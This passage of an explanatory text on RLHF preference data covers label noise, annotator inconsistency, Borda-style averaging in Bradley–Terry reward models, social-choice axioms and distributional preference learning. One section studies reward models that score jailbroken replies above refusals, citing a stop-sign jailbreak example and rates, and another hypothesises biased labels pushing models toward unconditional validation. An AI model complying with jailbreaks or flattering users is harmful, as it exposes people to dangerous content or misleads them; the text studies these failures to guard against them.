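At 50% corruption the model fell to chance, so its original lead over guessing was about 17 points. The 4.5 points lost at 30% corruption were about a quarter of that lead.

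Other studies found similar robustness. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in several datasets and saw little effect on accuracy until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), making a quarter of the labels random lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 0.843 to 0.804.

A smaller margin is less clearly harmful. In the policy objective, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty for drift, so a developer can undo it by halving the penalty. Some of the original margin may also have been overconfidence. On one dataset, Shen and colleagues found that flipping 30% of labels cut the average gap between the reward model's probabilities and its actual success rate from 0.183 to 0.086.

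With 10% of labels swapped, Wu's smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, and with 30% swapped it ranked 20% differently. The swaps don't account for all of these differences, because any two training runs will disagree on some pairs. The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

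Wu then ran best-of-n sampling with each reward model, on up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and graded the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The gain over a random pick was 0.335 for the clean model and shrank to zero at 50% corruption. The top score from every corrupted model still rose as the number of answers increased. This happens with any scorer, even a random one, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be greater than the highest of eight, so a developer can't tell from a rising score that the selection has stopped working.

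Wu could detect even 10% corruption by comparing several trained models with models trained on clean labels, but developers usually don't have clean labels for this comparison.

Which labels were swapped mattered more than how many. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins changed the smaller model's ranking on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as 50% random corruption did. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins changed 23%. Wu takes this as a warning, since people and AI judges are least sure about close calls. However, an annotator with no firm view of a close pair would pick the "wrong" answer only about half the time, so reversing every close pair, as this experiment did, resembles a shared bias more than indecision.

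*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that flipping the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest preference strength improved the reward model. The paper's explanation is that many of the original labels were wrong.

### Asking the same person twice

Few preference datasets record the same person judging the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs in total again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

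With 75 comparisons from ten people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies, and the difference between "much" and "slightly" could be chance. The researchers still thought the slight preferences were too unreliable to use, so they kept only the clear ones, 291 of the 673 comparisons in which participants had picked a side.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much steadier judgments. Eight annotators rated the similarity of paired answers from 1 to 5, and each rated three of the pairs again with the order reversed. The two ratings matched in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and never differed by more than one point.

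The similarity study's 16 out of 24 (67%) is almost the same as the memory study's 68%, but the two studies count misses differently. In the similarity study, a rating that drops from 4 to 3 counts as a miss, while in the memory study a miss means that the person no longer preferred the answer they had picked.

Several other differences favour the similarity study. Its repeats came in the same session, at least 12 items after the original, so some annotators may have remembered their rating. Its instructions defined every point on the scale, gave worked examples, and told annotators not to consider which answer was better. The memory study asked people which answer they would rather receive, without saying what should count. Readers can also check similarity by comparing the two texts, whereas their preference depends on what they want from them.

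Verdicts are also less consistent when the answers are harder to tell apart. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate students compared pairs of answers, and each pair was judged in both presentation orders. The verdicts for the two orders conflicted in 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in 33.2% when they all came from one strong model. Different people judged the two orders, so these figures combine disagreement between people with any effect of order. RLHF mostly uses the harder kind of pair, since the policy's answers to one prompt tend to be alike.

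Fixed criteria can make judgments more consistent, at least for AI judges. In the same study, a judge that wrote down its criteria once per question and applied them to every pair contradicted itself 16.1% less often.

Even when one person reads one text, some judgments can be more stable than others. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but changed labels in every myth.

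### Answers from people who have no preference

An unstable answer may come from someone who had no opinion to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same survey question at different times gave almost unrelated answers. He called such responses non-attitudes. Later psychologists, including Paul Slovic, argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, out of whatever considerations are on their mind. Such an answer contains some information, but it may change with the wording or timing of the question.

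Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply both ideas to RLHF. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers, they found 44 cases where one person scored the same exchange at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One person gave the reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed the first case as a non-attitude and the second as a constructed preference, since a reader can see a neutral answer as balanced or as evasive. In all, they counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences and five cases of other kinds.

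Those 44 cases are not evidence of how common instability is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being unstable. Their sorting also relied partly on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. If inconsistency were just noise, it should not shift ratings in one direction.

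Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. Inconsistency is measured by how widely a person's ratings spread across prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with a random baseline for that person. Someone who rates almost everything on a theme between 90 and 100 will therefore look consistent, while someone who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones will have a wide spread. The baseline should correct for some of this. Still, the 18.6% shows that the majority verdict depends heavily on which annotators are in the pool, but it is weaker evidence that the removed annotators were unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would give a better reward model.

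The researchers argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

PluriHarms also contains pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. Two prompts asked how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses, and 22% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart. But the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3, because as many people rated the second prompt higher as rated it lower. Two other prompts asked how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. A similar share of annotators, 24%, rated these more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7 because one wording sounded worse to people in general. A larger pool of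 annotators would give a more precise estimate for the app prompts, but would only confirm the 15-point difference between the reactor prompts.

The same distinction applies to comparisons. Suppose people are evenly split between answers A and B. The share of 100 independent annotators who pick A will typically differ from 50% by about 5 points, and the share of 10,000 by about half a point. Now suppose a tiring interface or an ambiguous instruction raises one in five annotators' chance of picking A from 50% to 65%. The expected share is then 53%, however many annotators there are.

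Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write this as

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta,$$

where $p_0$ is the preference without the disturbance, $f$ the fraction of labels it affects and $\delta$ the change it causes. In the example, $f\delta = 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.03$. The reward model learns a gap of $\ln(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$ between two answers that people like equally. In the ideal policy under the drift penalty $\beta$, the odds of A against B are then $e^{0.12/\beta}$ times what they would have been. That is 13% higher at $\beta = 1$, and more than three times as high at $\beta = 0.1$.

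Correlation between annotators makes their average judgment less precise but doesn't shift it. If groups of 200 annotators share working conditions, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for clustered observations makes 1,000 annotators equivalent to about 48 independent ones. A shared shift remains in the average even if the annotators' errors are otherwise independent.

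Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned with how strain might affect annotators' choices. They suggest that annotators who spend long periods on distressing material may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for an audit, and have no direct evidence that it has happened. Most of what is publicly known about strain comes from content moderators, who do different work from people ranking answers, although the same contractors may employ both.

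They make five testable predictions. One is that an annotator's liking for validating answers grows with exposure to such material, which only companies with records of individual annotators could check. They also predict that finished models will show the pattern mainly on prompts about distress and hardly at all on neutral questions. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after researchers controlled for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. The pattern could also appear because a company made its model comforting on purpose.

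Common quality checks are poor at finding errors that annotators share. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected people's preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its judgments into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The reliability between halves was 0.975 for labelled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabelled ones, so averages can be very stable even if individual choices are not. But both halves used the same interface and instructions, so any bias from these would appear in both.

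Methods that correct for noise have a related weakness. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how often each annotator reports the wrong preference and gives less weight to unreliable labels. It assumes that "a latent true preference exists". If every annotator has the same bias, the method will treat that bias as the true preference.

Label errors that depend on some feature of the answers also harm training. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance of a flipped label depended on features such as length, and standard training methods lost accuracy sharply as flips increased. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with flips that favoured shorter answers. Once the length-based flips reached 20%, a method designed to handle noisy labels did worse than plain DPO.

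Some shared errors are easy to fix. Showing the two answers in random order, as Wu did, makes a general preference for the left-hand answer average out. Errors caused by the wording of the instructions are harder to remove, because annotators usually all see the same wording unless the developers vary it on purpose.

### Weak preferences

A choice that changes on repetition can still be evidence of a preference. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry formula represents as a reward gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such choices can be defensible.

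The memory study fits this reading quite well. If each person had kept the same 80% chance of choosing one of the answers on both days, their choices would have matched $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time, which is the rate observed. So the 68% doesn't show that anyone's preference changed in three days. By the same calculation, which ignores people who switched to "about the same", "slightly better" corresponds to odds of about 71 to 29, and "much better" to about 85 to 15. On this view, the slight preferences that the researchers dropped were still weak evidence. Leaving them out of a test set still makes sense, because at odds of 71 to 29 even a perfect reward model would match only about 71% of the labels.

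Non-attitudes would also do little harm if they produced purely random choices, since the formula would give both answers the same score. In practice, a reward model sees most pairs only once and fits some pattern to the random choices. When half of Wu's labels were swapped, which leaves no information in them, the reward model still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

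The defence works least well when choices vary for a reason that the policy shouldn't learn. A 75% preference for A may mean that people find A somewhat better, or that three quarters of them read the instructions in a way that favours it, and the labels are the same either way. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest adding a small set of repeated items to each dataset. Repeating a pair with the same instructions measures how much a person's choices vary, and repeating it with reworded instructions shows whether the wording shifts everyone's choices in the same direction.

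## One score for helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's preference data

Annotators can also disagree because they are answering different questions. HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Wu used, has two parts. In both, annotators read a conversation with two possible final replies from an AI assistant. They chose the more helpful and honest reply for one part and the more harmless reply for the other. A developer who fits a single reward model to both parts gives it only the conversations and the chosen and rejected replies, without labels showing which question each annotator answered.

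Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information "hidden context". The term covers anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, including the annotator's identity, the date and random lapses of judgment. Their main result describes how a Bradley–Terry model averages over hidden context.

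### Scores follow win rates

Suppose annotators compare every pair of answers to a prompt equally often, and write $p(a,b)$ for the share of those choices that go to $a$ over $b$. The Borda count of an answer is its average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of answers and an answer has a 50% chance against itself. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted score ranks answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts.

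The proof builds on the balance of pushes described earlier. At the best fit, the upward and downward pushes on each answer's score cancel, so

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c).$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is its actual number of wins. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so an answer with more actual wins needs a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data and lets every answer have its own score. It also allows a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

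A win doesn't record how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. Suppose 60% of annotators get 1 unit of benefit from answer A and none from B, while the other 40% get 10 units from B and none from A. If everyone always picks the answer that benefits them more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$ in A's favour. But B's average benefit is 0.4 × 10 = 4.0, and A's is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

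Training a policy on these scores can widen the difference. If the starting policy writes A and B equally often and the drift penalty β is 1, the best policy writes A 60% of the time. At β = 0.1 it writes A 98% of the time, and the average benefit falls from about 2.0 to about 0.7.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the assistant to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves answers for most users but badly hurts the few who need the grant.

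Even with more comparisons, it can be impossible to tell which answer is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give two cases in which answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the rest, so it's better than A on average. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so it's worse on average. Annotators split 50–50 in both cases, so no method that uses only the comparisons can tell them apart.

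The Borda order matches the order of average benefit if, for example, hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer independently, as when tired annotators misjudge all answers about equally. The two orders can differ when hidden context affects some answers more than others, as income does with advice about grants.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile. In effect, the fit ranks the answers by how much each annotator benefits from them, then averages each answer's ranks across annotators. This limits how much a few people with extreme preferences can move the result. That is bad for the students who need the grant, but the researchers point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

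### An answer that most people rank first can lose

With only two answers, the Bradley–Terry score is higher for the one that most annotators prefer, but with three it may not be. The benefits in this table come from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues. The last row gives the scores that solve the balance equations, with F fixed at 0.

| Annotators | Answer D | Answer E | Answer F |
|---|---|---|---|
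| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average benefit | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Fitted score | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

D is the first choice of 60% of annotators. It beats both E and F by 60 to 40 and has by far the highest average benefit. But E beats F by 90 to 10, so E has more total wins and gets the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a review of such results, describes this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. A developer can want this. For a risky request, the best choice may be a reply that declines the dangerous part and helps with the rest, even if it is nobody's favourite for helpfulness or harmlessness.

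Annotators can also change the winner of a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. Suppose some of D's supporters pretend to prefer F to E. Once slightly more than 10% of all annotators do this, E loses enough wins for D to take first place. Ordinary annotators have little reason to do this, but people who care about the outcome, for example on political questions, might.

### Reward models that prefer jailbroken replies

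A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a chatbot past its safety training. One example in *Distributional Preference Learning* asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Complying is more helpful than refusing, but also more harmful.

Suppose that annotators judging helpfulness pick the compliant reply 95% of the time, and annotators judging harmlessness pick the refusal 85% of the time. These figures are invented to show how a pooled reward model might score the two replies. If each group makes half of the comparisons, the compliant reply wins 55% of them and scores 0.20 higher than the refusal. If 60% of the comparisons concern harmlessness, the compliant reply wins only 47%, and the refusal scores 0.12 higher. The mix of comparisons that a company collects sets the trade-off between the two criteria, whether or not anyone intended it. The severity of the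 harm affects the scores only by making annotators pick the refusal more reliably, so once they all pick it, a reply that is ten times worse loses no more comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this by training reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open language model. They counted how often a reward model scored the jailbroken reply higher in 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts. Each pair had one safe reply and one jailbroken reply, from ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They also measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

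| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbroken reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

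The reward model trained only on harmlessness labels rarely scored a jailbroken reply above the other reply in the pair, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both kinds of labels judged helpfulness nearly as well as the one trained only on helpfulness labels, but it scored the jailbroken reply higher in a quarter of the pairs.

That quarter does not show what would happen with the original HH-RLHF labels. The researchers first trained on those labels and found that the criterion wasn't really hidden, because most helpfulness prompts were innocent requests and most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The pooled reward models learned to recognise the kind of prompt and apply the matching criterion. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite question. When GPT-3.5 answered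 the same question as the original annotators, it agreed with them only 63% of the time, so the new labels were also noisy.

The experiment therefore shows what can happen when nothing in the prompt indicates the criterion. This is probably closer to what happens with jailbreaks, which often disguise a harmful request as an innocent one. The researchers also tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot against any of them.

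### Learning a distribution of scores

The last four rows of the table come from the researchers' proposed remedy, distributional preference learning. The reward model outputs a whole distribution of possible scores for each answer, which is meant to represent how its value varies with the hidden context. In the simpler version, the distribution is a bell curve with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, both of which depend on the answer. The chance that an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

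$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The other version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced score levels. Training otherwise works as before, by making the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible.

Comparisons can reveal the spread because a divisive answer wins in an unusual pattern. If half of annotators love it and half hate it, it wins about half of its comparisons against weak and strong rivals alike. A wide distribution of scores can fit that pattern, but a single score can't, since a higher-scoring rival should always be harder to beat.

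A synthetic test of this used answers numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an answer's value equals its number. From 0.8 up, the value is equally likely to be twice the number or zero, so the average value still equals the number. But the Borda count drops at 0.8 from about 0.9 to about 0.45. The ordinary reward model followed the Borda count, and the distributional one gave answers above 0.8 a wide spread of scores.

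The spread can also be used to measure hidden context across a whole dataset, by calculating the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between answers' means. With bell curves, this share was 0.89 for a reward model trained on helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both. With ten levels, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A developer could treat such a drop as a warning of hidden context without knowing which criterion was behind each label.

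To guard against jailbreaks, the researchers replaced the mean score with the 1st percentile, the value that an answer's score has only a 1% chance of falling below. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, this is about $\mu-2.33s$. Suppose a jailbroken reply has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The jailbroken reply has the higher mean, but the refusal has the higher 1st percentile, −0.7 against −2.5.

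In the 187 pairs, the cautious rule cut the preference for jailbroken replies from 32.1% to 13.4% in the ten-level model and from 30.5% to 20.3% in the bell-curve model. The ordinary pooled model made 47 bad choices, compared with 25 for the cautious ten-level model and 38 for the cautious bell-curve model. The difference between 38 and 47 could easily be chance. Without the cautious rule, both distributional models did somewhat worse than the ordinary one, so most of the protection comes from the rule for using the distribution. That rule suits harm better than other kinds of disagreement. Information about Pell Grants also divides people, so its distribution is wide too. Its cautious score reflects the users who want it least, so a policy trained on that score would probably mention the grant even less.

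Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a developer who knows which question each annotator answered could train separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and combine them explicitly. The distributional method is for cases where nobody recorded this, such as when annotators interpret the same instructions differently.

### Cycles

Preferences in a pooled dataset can form a cycle even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators judge helpfulness and rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst. Another third judge honesty and rank them B, C, A, and the rest judge harmlessness and rank them C, A, B. Annotators then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

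The best Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C the same score because each reply wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, for a Borda count of one half. It therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although the real split is 67 to 33, and its average loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.693$. No set of scores can do better, however many comparisons annotators provide, but a model that stored the three preferences separately could reach 0.637.

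Replies can get equal scores because annotators can't tell them apart, because annotators are split between loving and hating one of them, or because their preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, and C over A). The policy can't distinguish these cases from the scores, which give it no incentive to make one of the replies more likely than another. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, even with only three annotators.

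### When one score is enough

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, set aside the question of whether annotators have true scores and started from the comparisons alone. They showed that a single score can reproduce the preferences exactly if, and only if, every answer can have a positive number $h$ such that

$$\frac{P(a \text{ chosen over } b)}{P(b \text{ chosen over } a)}=\frac{h(a)}{h(b)}$$

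for every pair that annotators compared. The score is then the logarithm of $h$.

It follows that, for any three answers, the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C must equal the odds of A against C. In the cycle, the first two odds are both 2, so the third should be 4, but it is one half. In the example with D, E and F, the odds are 1.5 for D against E and 9 for E against F, which implies 13.5 for D against F, but the actual odds are 1.5. Pooling two criteria will usually break this condition, even if each criterion satisfies it alone.

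Pukdee and colleagues also give a simple process that guarantees a single score. For each prompt, someone draws the chosen answer from one source and, independently, the rejected answer from another. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. A dataset that pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's can be built this way. A dataset in which people edit the rejected answer to produce the chosen one may be far from this process, because the two answers are closely related.

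If no single score fits, the Bradley–Terry loss still has a definite best answer. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a,b)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(a)-r(b))\big)\Big].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the true odds for a pair and the odds that the scores imply. The fitted scores therefore match the true odds as closely as any scores can, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it.

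They tested this on artificial data by altering a set of preferences so that no single score could fit them, without changing the best-fitting scores. With 131,072 comparisons, a small network found those scores about as accurately as it did on the unaltered preferences, but its predictions of how often one answer would beat another were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 on the unaltered data. More data brought the network closer to the best-fitting scores but couldn't remove the mismatch between those scores and the preferences.

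### The scores depend on which pairs people compare

Each pair counts in proportion to how often people compare it, so scores can change even if nobody's preferences do. The table shows the best-fitting scores for D, E and F, with F again fixed at 0, when both answers in each comparison are drawn independently from a policy that writes D more often than the other two.

| How often the policy writes D | Score of D | Score of E |
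|---|---|---|
| As often as E or F | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Twice as often | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Four times as often | 0.69 | 0.56 |

E leads because of its wins over F, but annotators compare E with F less often as D becomes more common. If the policy writes D more than twice as often as each of the others, D moves into first place.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* defines an answer's Borda count as its chance of beating another answer drawn from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. In the table's second row, D and E each have a 55% chance, so their scores tie. A reward model trained on a policy's own output therefore scores an answer roughly by how often it beats what that policy usually writes. When training changes the policy, the same preferences can produce a different ranking.

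Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found such departures in a different setting in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. A simulated robot arm pushed a cube, and a language model predicted how likely each of 12 outcomes was. A judge compared two outcomes at a time and picked the one nearer to what happened. The compared outcomes came mostly from the model's own predictions. In 107 of 153 conditions, the best Bradley–Terry fit ranked the outcomes differently from the Borda count.

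The training also spoiled accurate predictions, moving 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the given condition. Such outcomes can win comparisons by being close to what happened. The researchers calculated beforehand where the objective would lead, and the model ended up near that point. Training on the same comparisons with an objective that accounted for the judge's rule did not cause the shift. The experiment used one model, one task and one judge, and it treated the model's probabilities directly as Bradley–Terry strengths, so little can be inferred about chatbots from the size of the effect. Still, honest labels and more data did not help in this experiment because the formula did not match the judge's rule.

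The choice of comparisons also limits where a reward model is useful. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons about general instructions. The model trained on HH-RLHF was right 74.0% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the one trained on UltraFeedback itself. The learned gaps between answers were almost as large for HH-RLHF, but its safety-heavy comparisons covered less of the variation that mattered in the test.

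### Elections with annotators as voters

If annotators legitimately disagree, fitting a reward model combines their preferences much as an election does, and researchers can check it against the standards that voting theorists use. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) focused on two of these in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores produce that ranking.

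The example with D, E and F fails the second test. A majority prefers D to E, D to F and E to F, but the scores put E first. The Bradley–Terry fit passes the first test when every answer can have its own score, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda count. Real reward models can't score each answer separately, so they compute scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues proved that the method can fail both tests if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

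A version of their example with helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters shows how. Suppose each reply has two features, $x$ and $y$. Helpfulness rises with $x+y$ and harm rises with $x$ alone, so increasing $y$ makes a reply more helpful without making it more harmful. Annotators compare three replies with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and two thirds of their comparisons are about helpfulness. The best-fitting scores are 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The only weights that produce these scores are 0.47 on $x$ and zero on $y$.

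Now take a reply with features (−0.1, 0.2). It is slightly more helpful than the reply at (0, 0) and also less harmful, so both groups of annotators prefer it. Its score is −0.05, which is lower. Adding comparisons of near-copies to the training data doesn't solve the problem, because copies that are close enough barely change the best fit. (Ge and colleagues' published proof contains a wrong value, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report that it can be corrected and the result stands.)

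Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, trace the failure to disagreement among voters. When voters disagree, the loss penalises large scores in either direction, so the fit can't satisfy every comparison by making the weights bigger. Pairs that are common or far apart affect the loss most, and fitting them can mean getting a small difference wrong even when everyone agrees on it.

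Hollender and Kraiczy also found that more flexible reward models can have the same problem. They give counterexamples for polynomial scores of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width. For the networks, the number of answers in the counterexample grows with the cube of the width. Every such network therefore fails on some dataset, but that dataset may have to be large and unusual. The result doesn't show how often the very large networks in real use rank a worse answer above one that everyone prefers.

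For weighted sums, Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity failures disappear, under some further assumptions, if the data's comparisons are spread equally over all directions in the feature space and all pairs are equally far apart. Majority failures can remain. Nasipuri and colleagues instead changed the training, adding a penalty for each unanimous or majority preference that the weighted sum got wrong. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, this cut the total number of violations by 16% compared with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

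### One annotator per pair

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works so well in practice, despite failing such basic tests, because developers usually have only one annotator judge each pair. They assume that exactly one person judges each pair of answers to a prompt, though different people may judge different pairs and the choices may form cycles. Under this assumption, they prove that the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency. They also prove that it gives the highest score to any answer that beats all the others, which voting theorists call Condorcet consistency.

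With one label per pair, each answer either wins or loses against each rival, so ranking answers by Borda count is the same as ranking them by number of wins. An answer that beats all its rivals has the most wins. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the number of wins falls by one at each place, so the scores reproduce that ranking. The fit can still fail Pareto optimality. If one annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all three get equal scores even though every available comparison of A and B favours A.

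The assumption is a fair description of InstructGPT's rankings, but the guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the "majority" on each pair is one person. If we draw an annotator at random for each of the three pairs from those who judged D, E and F, D wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and so does E. F wins both 4% of the time, and the labels form a cycle 24% of the time. The fitted scores will match the labels in each case, but the labels identify the first choice of most annotators only about a third of the time.

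The theorem also assumes that each answer can have its own score. HH-RLHF has only two replies per conversation, so a reward model that treated each conversation separately would satisfy the axioms trivially and learn nothing useful for new conversations. To score new replies, the network has to generalise from thousands of similar cases, judged by different people using two criteria. Its scores then tend towards the average of those judgments, which reintroduces Borda counting and its problems.

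Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money on labels. For developers who collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote on each pair first and training only on the majority preferences. The fitted model then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule. If annotators give complete rankings, this rule satisfies all four standards that Xiao and colleagues consider. With D, E and F, it puts D first, as most annotators want.

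The same change makes the first example worse. A majority vote between A and B turns a 60–40 split into a unanimous win for A, so the scores don't reflect the 40% who gain ten times as much from B. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training keeps the proportions. Xiao and colleagues argue that a chatbot, unlike an election, doesn't have to pick one winner, and that it would be fairer to give each answer in proportion to how many people prefer it. The ideal policy at β = 1 does this if it starts out writing both answers equally often, but it gives the 40% no extra weight for how much they gain.

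## Judging clips of agents in simulated environments

In the comparisons so far, an annotator reads two answers to one prompt, and each episode ends after one answer. Researchers first scaled up the method on tasks where an agent takes many actions in a row, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks using people's choices between short clips of the agents' behavior.

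Most of the annotators were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't compare them. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. Such a clip is called a trajectory segment because it is a short piece of the agent's full run, or trajectory.

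### Summing the reward inside a clip

Reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, but the annotator judges the clip as a whole. Christiano and colleagues bridged the gap by assuming that the choice depends on the rewards added up over the clip:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred to clip 2})=\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big),$$

where $s_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it does. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a sum in place of a single score. Later researchers call the sum the partial return, since "return" means the total reward of a whole run and a clip covers only part of one.

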